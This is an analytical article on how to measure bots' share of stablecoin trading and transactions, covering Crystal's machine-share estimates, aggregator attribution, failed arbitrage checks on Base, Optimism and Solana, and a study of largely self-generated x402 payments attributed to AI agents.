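Arrakis (2026) was more willing to leave traders unidentified. It studied seven markets on Hyperliquid, a venue for perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. It classed 12.8 percent of the volume as retail and 16 percent as market making or arbitrage, and left 71.2 percent unclassified. Arrakis also had information that Crystal lacks, because Hyperliquid marks market orders that people place through its website. But it still could not distinguish a bot from a person who placed only limit orders, which wait for a chosen price.

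#### Machine share over time

Curtis writes that the machine share "barely strayed" from its average of 65 percent, but it fell to about 43 percent in June 2025. Curtis attributes the dip to a wave of retail trading as prices rose. The share then recovered and showed no lasting upward trend.

Curtis infers from this that rising volume is evidence of more machines rather than growing human adoption, but that doesn't follow. If machines always account for 65 percent of volume, other traders account for 35 dollars of every extra 100, and their volume doubles when the total does. A stable share is therefore a good reason to discount only part of the increase as evidence of adoption.

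#### Differences between coins

The coins differ much more than the months do. On Ethereum-compatible chains in June 2026, Crystal found these shares:

| Coin | Machine share of DEX volume |
|---|---|
| USD1, from World Liberty | about 82% |
| EURC, Circle's euro coin | about 80% |
| USDC | about 70% |
| USDT | 59% |
| RLUSD, from Ripple, and DAI | about 17% |

Curtis interprets the EURC figure as arbitrage between euros and dollars, and warns against citing USD1's trading growth as adoption. Both interpretations are plausible. The claim that RLUSD and DAI have "a real human footprint" is less well supported, because individual-scale wallets made only about a third of the two coins' volume, and the middle group, active traders, made about half.

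Bots also trade mostly against volatile assets. The busiest addresses did about 90 percent of their volume that way, so Curtis attributes the apparent speculation to bots. But ordinary wallets also did about 70 percent of their volume against volatile assets. Swaps between dollar stablecoins make up a larger share of people's trading than of bots' trading, but still a minority.

#### Smaller trades and more heavy traders

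Between January 2025 and June 2026, the average stablecoin trade fell from about $2,940 to $700 on Ethereum-compatible chains and from $1,550 to $380 on Solana. On the Ethereum-compatible chains, the number of addresses making more than 2,000 trades a month rose from about 2,700 in early 2025 to a peak near 12,000, then fell to 7,200. Curtis describes this as growth in the number of machines.

Some of that growth could come simply from the fall in average trade size. An address that trades $1.5 million a month would make about 510 trades at the old average size and about 2,140 at the new one, so it would cross the limit without trading more money or becoming more automated.

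The drop from the peak is also uncertain because the June data cover only the first 25 days. An address needed 80 trades a day to reach 2,000 in that time, compared with 67 in a full month. The 26 to 28 active days are more than 25, so they must come from other months or from scaling up.

### Orders that pass through aggregators

An aggregator looks for the best price by splitting a customer's order among several pools or sending it through them in turn. Curtis classifies aggregators as machines, alongside arbitrage bots, although people place many of the orders that aggregators handle. This classification matters most on Solana, where aggregators handled more than 70 percent of DEX volume in autumn 2025, according to SolanaFloor's *The Rise of Aggregators in Solana DeFi*.

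Crystal took part of its data from Dune but doesn't say which tables it used. The omission matters because of how tables such as *dex.trades*, one likely candidate, record trades. According to Dune's documentation, *dex.trades* has a separate row for each pool that an order passes through. Each row names the "taker", which received the tokens and may be a contract, and the account that sent the transaction. An analyst can treat either one as the trader.

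Suppose that 1,000 people each place one order of $600 in a month, and an aggregator splits every order equally among three pools:

| Who counts as the trader | Addresses | Trades per address | Total volume | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aggregator's contract | 1 | 3,000 | $600,000 | Machine |
| The account that sent the transaction | 1,000 | 3 | $600,000 | Individual |

The whole $600,000 moves from one class to the other, although nobody has traded differently. When an order goes through several pools in turn, the table also counts the same money more than once, as with Ana's swap.

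Some details suggest that Crystal attributed at least some aggregator trades to the customers who placed them. Curtis reports that more than 90 percent of retail orders on Solana go through aggregators, which would be hard to know if the trades were recorded only under the aggregators' addresses. Jupiter handled 81.6 percent of Solana's aggregator activity in one week of autumn 2025, so it might also have ranked above Wintermute if its customers' volume had counted as its own. But Jupiter's volume could be split across many addresses, so its rank isn't conclusive evidence.

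Using the sender's account also misclassifies some trades. On CoW, one of the aggregators that Curtis names, specialised firms submit trades for customers, so the sender is usually a bot even when a person placed the order.

Curtis also counts proprietary automated market makers as machines. These are private pools that a trading firm funds with its own money and that receive orders only through aggregators. One of them, BisonFi, opened on Solana in December 2025 and has no website. Such pools carried about 18 percent of the stablecoin volume in Crystal's data, nearly all of it on Solana. SolanaFloor's *Solana Prop AMM Volume Share Drops Below 50%* reported in May 2026 that their share of all Solana DEX trading had fallen below half.

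Private and public pools are both programs, so both are automated. If a trade counted as machine volume because a pool was on one side of it, the machine share of DEX trading would be close to 100 percent by definition. A useful bot share has to depend on who decided to trade with the pool. Curtis does not say whether a person's order counts as machine volume when it ends up at BisonFi.

### Error rates and other estimates

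Crystal publishes no error rate and calls its method a classification, "not a definitive census". *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* suggests the task is hard. Its best classifier was right for 83 percent of addresses, and the two people who labelled the sample by hand disagreed about 31 of the 270. The classifier's error rate can't be applied to Crystal's volume share, because misclassifying one address as large as Wintermute's would change that share more than misclassifying thousands of small ones.

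Crystal also has a commercial interest in finding that most raw volume comes from bots, because it sells a product that breaks down stablecoin volume by type of address, which the article advertises at the end. Outsiders could check the result if Crystal published its cut-offs and explained how it treated aggregators.

Chen and colleagues did publish their cut-offs, although they also set them by hand. They counted an address as high-frequency if it met all of these conditions:

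- It made at least 150 swaps between January 2023 and June 2024.
- The median gap between its swaps was no more than two minutes.
- Nine in ten gaps lasted no more than 15 minutes.
- No more than a fifth of the gaps exceeded an hour.

The researchers excluded aggregators and other routers, transactions with more than one swap, and tokens that Binance did not list. The remaining 477 addresses made 29.9 million swaps worth more than $102 billion. These were about 22 percent of all swaps on Arbitrum, whereas Crystal attributes two thirds of trades to machines.

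The gap is not very surprising, because Chen and colleagues left out arbitrage that takes several swaps, which bots dominate, and all trades that went through an aggregator. Their 22 percent is better read as a low estimate for one chain in an earlier period. Their study also supports sorting traders by behaviour instead of by label, since a commercial label database linked only eight of the 477 addresses to professional trading firms and had no useful label for 442.

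Sealaunch's *The Hidden Force Driving DEX Volumes*, apparently from early 2025, identified bots by a single rule, more than 1,000 transactions a day. Addresses above that limit made about half of DEX volume on Solana, 35 percent on Base and Arbitrum, and 15 percent on Ethereum. Omelchenko's *Spot ETH Trades Hit Record $519 Billion in August* reports a CEX.IO estimate that put the bot share on Ethereum at more than 73 percent in August 2025. Bot activity is unlikely to have grown that fast, and Sealaunch's limit suits Ethereum badly because higher fees there favour fewer and larger trades. According to Curtis, trades above $100,000 make up less than 1 percent of stablecoin trades on Ethereum but about 56 percent of the volume.

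Other researchers have looked only for arbitrage against prices on centralised exchanges. *Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance* (2024) attributed $132 billion of the $460 billion traded on Ethereum's five largest DEXs to it, or nearly 30 percent. Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026), in *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, showed how much such a figure depends on the method. They applied several to one pool that trades ether against USDT, for 13 to 29 September 2025:

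| | Average daily volume | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All swaps | $6.4 million | 100% |
| Arbitrage, by strict rules for recognising it | $2.0 million | 31% |
| Arbitrage, predicted by a model with smooth price changes | $0.4 million | 6% |
| Arbitrage, predicted by a model with sudden price jumps | $3.7 million | 58% |

Ladóczki and colleagues favour the last estimate and suggest that hidden arbitrageurs made much of the volume that the strict rules missed. They may be right, since the rules discard any trade that was publicly visible before it entered a block. But the model leaves out ordinary traders, whose swaps sometimes correct a price by accident. It also does not reproduce the trading very closely, since it predicts about 507 arbitrage trades a day and the strict rules found 737.

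None of these estimates confirms Crystal's 65 percent, but they make a large automated share on DEXs very likely. They also show that using a different definition can halve the measured share.

### Why the share does not apply to all transfers

Dune counted $568 billion of stablecoin trading on DEXs in January 2026, or 6 percent of that month's stablecoin transfer volume. If bots made 65 percent of those trades, their DEX trading accounts for about 4 percent of all transfer volume. Applying the same share to the other 94 percent would assume that bots are equally common in activities that Crystal did not study.

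Money moving in and out of DEX liquidity pools made up 61 percent of January's volume, and flash loans another 14 percent. The machine share of flash loans should be far above 65 percent, because they practically require software. On Tron, by contrast, Dune classes about 79 percent of USDT volume as plain transfers and finds almost no use of DeFi. Crystal's machine shares do not cover Tron, and its method would not work on those transfers, because neither a company's payroll software nor an employee sending money home uses trading venues.

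## Bots' share of transactions and computation

Crystal's estimate covers completed trades, but on some blockchains with low fees, most transactions sent by arbitrage bots don't result in a trade. In *To Wait or To Probe*, Wu and Öz (2026) counted 21 million successful arbitrages on Base between June 2025 and February 2026, and 986 million failed attempts by the same bots. The failed attempts added to the number of transactions and the gas used, but not to dollar volume.

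### Checking prices inside a transaction

An arbitrage bot on Ethereum usually finds a price gap before sending a transaction to exploit it. This is harder on Base and Optimism, layer 2 networks that process transactions separately and post a record of them to Ethereum. A central computer called a sequencer orders each network's transactions, and outsiders generally cannot see the ones still waiting. By the time a bot sees a price gap in a finished block, a rival may have closed it.

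Many bots therefore send transactions before they know whether there is anything to gain:

1. The bot calls its own smart contract, often with a list of pools to check or with no useful instructions at all.
2. While the transaction is running, the contract reads the current prices in several pools.
3. The contract calculates whether it could buy a token in one pool, sell it in another, and finish with more than it started with.
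4. If so, it makes the trades at once, within the same transaction. If not, it stops, and the bot's owner pays for the computation anyway.

*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) describes two transactions on Base that called the same function of the same contract. One read prices from several pools and ended without a trade. The other bought a token called TYBG with ether and sold it for more ether.

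The bots repeat these checks many times. One contract on Optimism received exactly the same instruction almost 8 million times and traded in 8,251 of those transactions, or about one in 970. The instruction could stay the same because the contract worked out what to trade, and how much, only when it ran.

### What a failed check costs

Speculative arbitrage is profitable when the success rate times the average profit per success exceeds the average cost per attempt. The ten arbitrage bots that used the most gas on Base traded in 0.58 percent of their transactions. A typical failed check used about 277,000 gas, and arbitrage bots on Base paid a median of 0.0061 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas between March 2024 and May 2025.

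If one ether costs $3,000, a check at that gas price costs about half a cent, and 172 checks cost 87 cents. Any arbitrage that earns more than 87 cents covers the failures before it. At a gas price of 1 gwei, the same 172 checks would cost $143, and few price gaps are worth that much. This rough calculation combines figures from different periods, but the result is close to what Wu and Öz measured later. Bots that searched this way spent an average of 0.000253 ether on gas for each success, or 76 cents at the same ether price.

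Low fees make speculative arbitrage possible, but most bots that try it lose money. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2026) compared the revenue and fees of 8,813 speculative arbitrage bots on Base. If only the fees for successful trades are counted, 84 percent of the bots made a profit. With the fees for failed attempts included, only 23 percent did, and the bots as a group lost 28 ether.

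Some of the losses probably came from short experiments. Wu and Öz found 504 bots searching for arbitrage in this way over four weeks after two new tokens launched on Base in September 2025, and 464 of them were active only during those weeks. New bots can keep the number of failed checks high even if most of them soon stop.

### Half the gas on Base and Optimism

Solmaz and colleagues measured how much of each network's computation these bots used. They identified contracts that had completed a profitable round trip through at least two trades, removed known routers and aggregators, and counted every transaction sent to the remaining contracts. A failed check therefore counts as bot activity if the same contract has succeeded at some other time.

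| | Base | Optimism | Arbitrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage bots' share of gas, first quarter of 2025 | 51% | 55% | 7% |
| Bots' share of transaction fees, same quarter | 23% | 17% | Not reported |
| Bot transactions touching an exchange that led to a trade | 6.3% | 12% | 52.6% |
| Median gas price bots paid, March 2024 to May 2025 | 0.0061 gwei | 0.0005 gwei | 0.01 gwei |

Bots used 51 percent of all gas on Base and 55 percent on Optimism. Nearly all of this went to transactions that touched an exchange without making a trade, which used 48 percent of all gas on Base and 52 percent on Optimism. On Ethereum, 95.8 percent of the arbitrage bots' transactions that touched an exchange led to a trade.

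The 51 and 55 percent figures cover only bots that trade in a loop on a single blockchain. They would leave out a payroll script, a market maker, a bot that trades between Base and Binance, or a contract that kept checking prices but never completed an arbitrage. The total automated share of gas must therefore have been higher, but the study does not show by how much.

The bots' share of fees was much smaller than their share of gas because they paid less per unit of gas. On Base, they paid an average of 0.0209 gwei, compared with 0.0710 for everyone else. The medians were much closer, at 0.0047 and 0.0057 gwei. Most of the difference in averages is probably due to a minority of other users who paid a lot for urgent transactions.

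#### Why Arbitrum was different

The arbitrage bots' gas use on Base and Optimism rose sharply after March 2024, when an Ethereum upgrade called Dencun made it much cheaper for layer 2 networks to post their data. Base also raised its target for the network's gas use roughly tenfold. Optimism raised its target too, but gas use by everyone other than the arbitrage bots did not rise consistently there, so most of the new capacity went to the bots.

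Arbitrum had no comparable surge, although the same cheaper data was available to it. Solmaz and colleagues suggest several reasons. Arbitrum's basic gas price cannot fall below 0.01 gwei, whereas prices on Base and Optimism could fall almost to zero when demand was low. Arbitrum also produced a block about every quarter of a second, compared with every two seconds on the other two networks, so there may have been smaller price gaps to exploit.

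The order of transactions also mattered. Base and Optimism prioritize higher fees, so a bot can offer a low fee and expect its check to run near the end of a block, after other people's trades have moved prices. For most of the study period, Arbitrum processed transactions in order of arrival, so a bot there had to time its check precisely.

Comparing the three networks can't separate these explanations, because Arbitrum differed from the other two in all these ways at once. Changes within a single network are more informative, and Base later made two such changes.

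### Base from June 2025 to February 2026

Wu and Öz found that arbitrage bots used 22.23 percent of Base's gas over these nine months. Successful arbitrages used only 1.31 percentage points of this, and failed attempts used the other 20.92. The waste came mostly from bots that looked for a profitable route while the transaction was running:

| How the bot found its route | Successful arbitrages | Failed attempts | Share of all gas on Base |
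|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned many pools during the transaction | 4.9 million | 934.3 million | 20.04% |
| Checked only the pools on the route it then used | 8.8 million | 27.6 million | 0.75% |
| Chose the route before sending the transaction | 7.7 million | 23.6 million | 1.45% |
| **All arbitrage bots** | **21.4 million** | **985.6 million** | **22.23%** |

The scanning bots succeeded in about 0.5 percent of their attempts. Wu and Öz report a higher average success rate, 4.58 percent, because they count every bot equally, regardless of how many transactions it sent, and the busiest bots failed more often than the typical one.

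#### From 51 percent to 22 percent

The bots' share of gas on Base may not have more than halved after early 2025, as a comparison of the two studies suggests, because they measure slightly different things. Their methods are similar, since Wu and Öz built on the approach of Solmaz and colleagues. Solmaz and colleagues counted everything sent to an arbitrage contract. Wu and Öz counted successful arbitrages, transactions that ended in an error, and transactions that left no log entry from any outside contract and carried practically no ether.

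The two studies also identified some checks differently. The earlier study counted a failed check only if it touched a known exchange pool. Wu and Öz included checks in which a bot estimates a pool's prices by looking up how many tokens the pool holds in a token contract's records. It is not clear which definition gives the larger total.

The two figures also cover different periods. The 51 percent is for a single quarter, while the 22 percent is an average over nine months in which the share changed considerably.

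The weekly figures from Wu and Öz are better evidence of a fall, because they use one definition throughout. In the weeks before 7 July 2025, failed attempts by scanning bots used between a third and nearly half of Base's gas, close to the level in the earlier study. In the week beginning 10 August, failed attempts by all arbitrage bots used 16.1 percent. Base's total gas use was about 15 trillion units that week, about the same as the weekly level in the month before, so the share did not fall just because other activity grew.

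#### Faster ordering and higher fees

On 7 July 2025, Base introduced Flashblocks, which divide each two-second block into 200-millisecond slices. The early slices have little room, so a transaction that scans dozens of pools may have to wait while a lighter one takes the profit. Wu and Öz found that the number of active scanning bots fell from 782 in the four weeks before the change to 157 in the four weeks after it.

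But the remaining bots each sent far more transactions, and the scanning bots' failed attempts rose by 3 percent in total. The large drop in gas use came only in the week of 10 August, when three very active bots stopped and a fourth cut its gas use by three quarters. The weekly number of scanning bots had also been falling before Flashblocks began, from 309 in mid-June to 125 in early July. Flashblocks probably drove out many of the heaviest scanners, but it does not explain the whole fall in gas use.

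Base then raised the cost of failed transactions by setting a minimum gas price of 0.0002 gwei on 4 December 2025 and increasing it in steps to 0.005 gwei by 19 February 2026. Over this period, scanning bots fell from 22 percent of active arbitrage bots to 8.4 percent. Those that left tended to be bots whose trades were too small to cover the cost of their failures, while bots that failed often but made large trades could still afford to stay.

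The final minimum was half of Arbitrum's and slightly below the median price that bots had paid on Base in 2024 and early 2025, so it didn't make checks unusually expensive. It did end the quiet periods when checks were almost free. As the minimum rose, failed attempts used a smaller share of gas, except for a temporary increase in late January and February, when several new tokens attracted bots. Wu and Öz are cautious about attributing the decline to the minimum, because trading was also slow in December and early January, and their data include only about a week after the last increase in the minimum.

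### Transactions that change nothing

Pahari and colleagues looked for transactions that run a smart contract but change no balances or stored values apart from the fee, without first identifying bots. The study covers September 2023 to July 2025, so most of its Base data predate Flashblocks.

| | Ethereum | Optimism | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions that changed nothing | 2.6% | 24.4% | 37.5% |
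| Share of these from identified arbitrage and liquidation bots | 3% | 73% | Nearly 60% |
| The same bots' share of all transactions, including successes | 0.3% | 19% | 22% |

The last row is the sum of the bots' successful transactions and the ones that changed nothing, divided by the total for each blockchain. The row also includes liquidation bots, which repay part of a risky loan in exchange for the borrower's collateral at a discount.

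These bots sent 22 percent of Base's transactions over the whole period, whereas arbitrage bots used 51 percent of its gas in early 2025. The first figure is lower partly because it includes the months before Dencun, when there was much less speculative arbitrage. The bots' share of gas can also be much larger than their share of transactions, because a check that reads dozens of pools uses far more gas than a simple payment.

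According to the paper's summary, speculative bots accounted for 57 percent of the transactions that changed nothing on Optimism and 68 percent of those on Base. The detailed counts give about 68 percent for Optimism and 55 percent for Base, so the summary probably swaps the two networks.

Some transactions that change nothing come from people. A person's swap can fail because the price moved too far before it ran, and some wallets request permission to spend a token when they already have that permission. On Ethereum, 69 percent of the transactions that changed nothing ended in an error, and the contracts involved most often included exchange routers that ordinary traders use. Some address poisoning, the fraud described earlier, also uses transfers of zero tokens. On Base, eight contracts with no obvious purpose received about 72 million transactions that changed nothing. Those transactions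 were almost certainly automated, but they were not among the ones identified as coming from arbitrage and liquidation bots.

#### Failures that never reach the ledger

Ethereum's figures are low partly because counting transactions on the blockchain misses many of its bots' failed attempts. Bots there can use services that simulate a transaction first and submit it only if it will succeed. Pahari and colleagues also found that of 24.2 million publicly pending transactions involving known bots, only 17 percent were ever included in a block. On Base and Optimism, the sequencer generally includes whatever it receives, so most failed attempts are recorded on the blockchain.

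One reported total for September 2026 is 557 million stablecoin transfers, but no method is given, so readers can't tell which blockchains and coins it covers or whether a swap like Ana's counts once or three times. Such a total would not include failed checks, which arbitrage bots on Base alone made about 110 million times a month on average in the period Wu and Öz studied.

### Solana

Failed transactions are also cheap on Solana, where the basic fee is 0.000005 SOL (the network's own coin) per signature. A thousand failures with one signature each cost as little as 0.005 SOL. Zheng and colleagues studied 200 addresses from the leaderboards of the bot services Trojan and SolanaMevBot. Together, the addresses sent 44.1 million transactions in October 2025.

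The researchers grouped the addresses by how often they sent transactions, how often these succeeded, what they paid in fees, and how many tokens they used. The transaction counts below are approximate and follow from the figures that the study gives for one widely used token:

| Group | Addresses | Transactions | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very active arbitrage, mostly failing | 11 | 23.7 million | 10.5% |
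| Very active arbitrage, mostly succeeding | 12 | 11.6 million | 91.8% |
| Occasional arbitrage, mostly failing | 33 | 27,000 | 7.3% |
| Automated trading, mainly of new tokens | 102 | 209,000 | 99.5% |
| Fitted no group | 42 | 8.6 million | Not reported |

Twenty-three addresses sent about 80 percent of the transactions. The 102 trading addresses made up half the sample but sent less than 1 percent, so a typical bot in the sample is not representative of the bots that sent most of the transactions.

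The success rates can't be compared with those on Base. Zheng and colleagues call a transaction successful if it finishes without an error, whether or not it makes money. In the arbitrage group that mostly succeeded, only 43 percent of the roughly 463,000 transactions in one profit comparison were profitable. By Zheng and colleagues' definition, the ten largest arbitrage bots on Base would have a success rate above 99.99 percent, because their contracts usually stop without an error when they find nothing to trade.

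To check the groups, two people examined 53 addresses by hand. They found trades that started and ended with the same token at 37 of the 38 arbitrage addresses, and one-way trading at all 15 others. The groups also matched the services well. Among addresses that fitted a group, all 96 Trojan addresses were in the trading group, and 56 of the 62 SolanaMevBot addresses were in the arbitrage groups.

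The match was weaker when Zheng and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 leaderboard addresses from February 2026. All 100 addresses from Axiom, another trading service, fitted the trading group. But of the 100 SolanaMevBot addresses, only 47 fitted the arbitrage groups, 20 looked more like trading bots, and 33 fitted no group.

Every address in these checks came from a list of bots, so they test only whether the method can tell one kind of bot from another, not whether it can tell a bot from a person. The sample also includes only the highest-ranked addresses from a few services, which is not enough to estimate what share of Solana's transactions bots send.

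## Payments attributed to AI agents through x402

Most of the bots described so far trade tokens. Since May 2025, software has also been able to buy things on the web through x402, a Coinbase protocol in which the buyer makes a small stablecoin transfer for each purchase. Its backers promote it for AI agents, programs in which an AI model decides what to do next, and commentators often cite its payment counts as evidence that such agents already spend money on their own. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, which is tiny compared with the trillions of dollars of stablecoins that move each month. About 85 percent of the payments went from an address to itself or to another address in the same linked group.

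### From request to settlement

The name refers to status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers set aside in the 1990s for a payment system that nobody then built. A purchase now works like this:

1. A program asks a server for something, such as a web search that costs one cent.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, and the address to pay.
3. The program signs an authorisation to move one cent of USDC from its own address to the seller's, and repeats the request with the signature attached.
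4. A facilitator, usually a company, checks the signature and submits it to the blockchain in a transaction of its own. The facilitator pays the gas.
5. The USDC contract moves the cent and writes two log entries, one for the transfer and one showing that it used a signed authorisation.
6. The server delivers the search results.

The facilitator sends the transaction, so the buyer needs no ether and pays no gas. An analyst who treated the sender as the customer would therefore attribute millions of other people's purchases to a few facilitators. Ling and colleagues avoided this error by reading the payer from the signed authorisation. Aggregators cause the same confusion in trading data.

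Nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402, because the program and the server exchange the 402 messages off-chain. The payment uses a signed authorisation, an older and more general feature of USDC that shops, trading venues and bridges also use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) concludes that an x402 payment is indistinguishable on-chain from any other USDC transfer made with a signed authorisation. The record also doesn't show whether an AI was involved. Hodge (2026) notes in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, that anyone can write a script that goes through the same steps and leaves the same record.

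### The rule for finding x402 payments

Ling and colleagues counted a USDC transfer as an x402 payment, or "settlement", if it used a signed authorisation and a known facilitator had submitted it. Either condition alone gives a very different total:

| What counts | Settlements | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer from an address that has ever relayed an authorisation | Not reported | $42.3 billion |
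| Every transfer that used a signed authorisation | 140.3 million | $772.1 million |
| Signed authorisations that a listed facilitator relayed | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |

The list of facilitators combines Allium's labels with those of x402scan, a website that tracks the protocol. The list contains 30 facilitators, which use 129 addresses in total. The two sources agree on 29 of the 30, but the list may still be incomplete because both could have missed the same facilitator.

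Such an omission would hardly affect the count, since adding all 3.6 million signed transfers on Base that fell outside the list would raise it by less than 3 percent. It could affect the total value far more, because those transfers carried $728 million. Most of that money moved in transfers above $1,000, which are unlikely to be agents buying data or computing.

*The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month*, by the data firm Bitquery, counted signed USDC transfers on five blockchains in August 2026 without using a list of known x402 facilitator addresses. The total was $2.59 billion, but 88 percent of it went through one bridge contract on Arbitrum. Such lists can go out of date, however. Between July and early September, 20 addresses funded from a common source relayed nine in ten of these payments on Base, while the one address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator relayed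 none.

### Why the usual signs of a bot fail

Crystal and others identified bots by constant activity and large numbers of trades. Those signs cannot separate real customers from fake ones when the real customers are programs. An AI agent that pays for every web search may make thousands of payments at any hour, all for the same fraction of a cent because that is the price of a search.

Shared funding is also weak evidence of fake activity. In other markets, hundreds of wallets with the same funder often belong to one person posing as many users, but a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may also fund them all from one account. Perfectly regular timing is slightly better evidence, since real demand usually varies, but a real agent can also run on a schedule.

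About 73 percent of payers across the whole network were active on only one day, compared with 2 percent of the payers behind fictitious payments. A wallet that stays active longer therefore does not necessarily belong to a real customer.

Ling and colleagues checked whether the money ended up with anyone outside the payer's own group, because someone faking a purchase can imitate a real customer's timing and prices but can't send money to an outsider without giving it up. They mapped three kinds of USDC transfer: the x402 payments, the transfers that first funded the payers, and the transfers that sellers made with the money they received. They grouped wallets into a cluster if one source had funded them and sent money to almost nobody else, or if their addresses had improbably similar endings. They didn't use exchanges and bridges to link wallets, because that would have made all of Binance's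 customers look like one operator.

### What the tiers contain

Each payment then went into one of these tiers:

- **Fictitious:** the payer and the recipient are the same address, or both belong to a cluster that no money ever leaves.
- **Internal:** both belong to the same cluster, but some money does leave it.
- **Unattributed:** the recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster.

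| | Settlements | Share of settlements | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 29.0 million | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | 87.2 million | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 20.5 million | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Three wallets made nearly all the fictitious payments, and four closed clusters made the rest. The three wallets began paying themselves on a large scale on 13 November 2025, made 27.1 million payments at roughly 20 a second, and stopped within two seconds of one another on 28 November. Self-payments like these probably account for about $23 million, more than half of all the value in the study, although the money never left the wallets.

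#### How much could be independent

Independent activity comes to $20.3 million if everything outside the fictitious tier is real, or at most $12.8 million without the internal payments. At the other extreme, Ling and colleagues counted only unattributed payments to services listed in Coinbase's public directory of x402 sellers, which totaled $187,861.

The directory is a poor guide to what agents buy. Its 25,163 listings on Base use only 811 payment addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Sellers in the directory took in $13.3 million, but more than 98 percent of it came from fictitious or internal payments.

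Independent commerce could total less than $187,861, because a seller could have paid itself from a wallet that the researchers failed to link to it. The total could also be much higher, since sellers don't have to join the directory. Even a payment between two unrelated parties may have come from an ordinary script, so the range from $187,861 to $20.3 million is an estimate of independent commerce, not of spending by AI.

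### One operator's money

The largest internal cluster belongs to lnpay, a payment service whose main receiving address took in 23 percent of all the settlements on Base. Its money moved in a circle:

1. A funding address put in $10,000 of USDC and sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets.
2. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving address, for a total of $415,765, or about 1.3 cents each.
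3. The receiving address sent $408,848 of this, or 98.34 percent, back to the funding address.

Giving 337 wallets at least $40 each takes at least $13,480, which is more than the original $10,000, so the funder must have reused returned money or added more. If the $10,000 was the only outside money, it circulated about 42 times. The wallets also received $1.26 million through x402, all but $314 of it from one another. All of lnpay's receipts except $6,917 returned to the funder. Ling and colleagues classed the payments as internal instead of fictitious because that $6,917 left the cluster.

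#### The same pattern at a custodial service

A real business could produce the same circular flow. Suppose a company manages wallets for customers' AI agents. The customers pay by card, the company puts USDC into their wallets from its own treasury, and the agents spend it at the company's receiving address. The company then returns the USDC to its treasury and pays the outside suppliers of the services from its bank account. The agents have bought real services, but the blockchain shows only the company's USDC leaving its treasury and returning.

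Ling and colleagues argue that no legitimate payment route returns a seller's receipts to the wallet that funded the buyers. That seems too strong, since lnpay would have a good reason to do it. They cite lnpay's product page when explaining that custodial services legitimately fund many wallets from one treasury. Elsewhere they accept that an internal cluster may be a custodial platform's ledger, and argue only that its entries aren't independent adoption, just as a card processor's internal bookkeeping doesn't count as new merchants. This narrower claim is sound. But they also call fictitious and internal payments together a "manufactured economy", and their evidence establishes this only for the fictitious ones.

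Evidence beyond shared funding supports the grouping of the three largest internal clusters, which made 51 percent of all settlements. For example, 70 percent of the payers in one cluster made their first payment on the same day, and in another the main recipient funded a payer and got the money back 16 seconds later. Even if every other internal cluster turned out to be independent, the fictitious and internal share would still be 72 percent. These patterns are good evidence that the addresses are connected, but they don't show whether customers were using the addresses, because a custodial platform could also activate thousands of wallets on one day.

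Payers of services in the directory also concentrated their payments more at certain times of day. On a scale where zero means equal activity at every hour, the typical payer of a listed service scored 0.79, compared with 0.12 in the internal clusters and 0.08 among the fictitious payers. This suggests that people or their working hours influence payments to the listed services. But an AI agent that monitored prices day and night would also score near zero, and a wallet that made all its payments in one afternoon would score high whether a person or a program ran it.

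### The unattributed payers

Ling and colleagues also trained a model to classify the 457,400 payers in the unattributed tier. It labeled 87.8 percent of them as behaving like manufactured traffic. They left this estimate out of their main results.

Seven people each looked at summaries of 500 payers' behaviour and labelled the payers organic, non-organic or ambiguous. By majority vote, 280 were non-organic, 158 organic and 62 ambiguous. Nobody knew who the payers were. The model was then trained on these labels, using much the same information the labellers had seen, such as the number of payments, their average size and the number of active days. If the labellers mistook busy AI agents for non-organic payers, the model learned the same mistake.

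The result also doesn't fit the model's test scores. The 87.8 percent figure comes from a majority vote of three versions of the model, which found only 84 to 85 percent of the non-organic payers in the labelled sample. At that rate, they would flag only about 85 percent of the tier even if every payer in it were non-organic. Voting may have raised the rate slightly, but more likely the unattributed payers differ from the sample, in which case the test scores are a poor guide to the model's accuracy on them. The published margin of error, about a tenth of a percentage point, doesn't include this uncertainty. The estimate is also a share of payers, so it can't be used to work out how much of the $12.8 million is real.

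### The cost of a large count

Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million settlements would cost $355,583 in gas, or about a quarter of a cent each, which the facilitators would pay. Someone who wanted a high count would need some USDC to send around, but would get nearly all of it back. If they sent it from a wallet to itself, they could reuse it immediately.

The $355,583 estimate is probably too high because it relies on 39 transactions from a single day in June 2026. Nearly four fifths of the settlements were in November and December 2025, before Base had finished raising its minimum gas price. A second calculation in the same paper gave a better estimate of $142,996, using 612 transactions spread over the different months and facilitators. This lower figure strengthens the argument that a large count is cheap to produce.

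There are also rewards for generating x402 payments. The website x402scan ranks services by completed payments, and promoters of some crypto tokens cite payment activity as a selling point. Ling and colleagues therefore conclude that the payment count measures the incentive to transact, not adoption.

Between October and December 2025, monthly active x402 payers on Base fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments per payer rose from 23 to 920. The largest lasting fall in daily payments, about 684,000, came on 1 January 2026, when the biggest facilitator began charging a fee for each settlement. Such a fall would be expected if many of the payments were worthwhile only while they were free, but several large operators wound down during the same month, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

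The seller figures are less impressive than the payment count. Bitquery found 54,383 addresses on Base that received a signed USDC payment in August 2026, and the median address received $2.50 that month. Fewer than 6 percent of July's sellers were paid again in August, but about three quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers with at least ten payments in July were. The number of these repeat sellers is a better sign of adoption than the number of payments, although it would include an operator that pays itself every day.

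### Other totals up to October 2026

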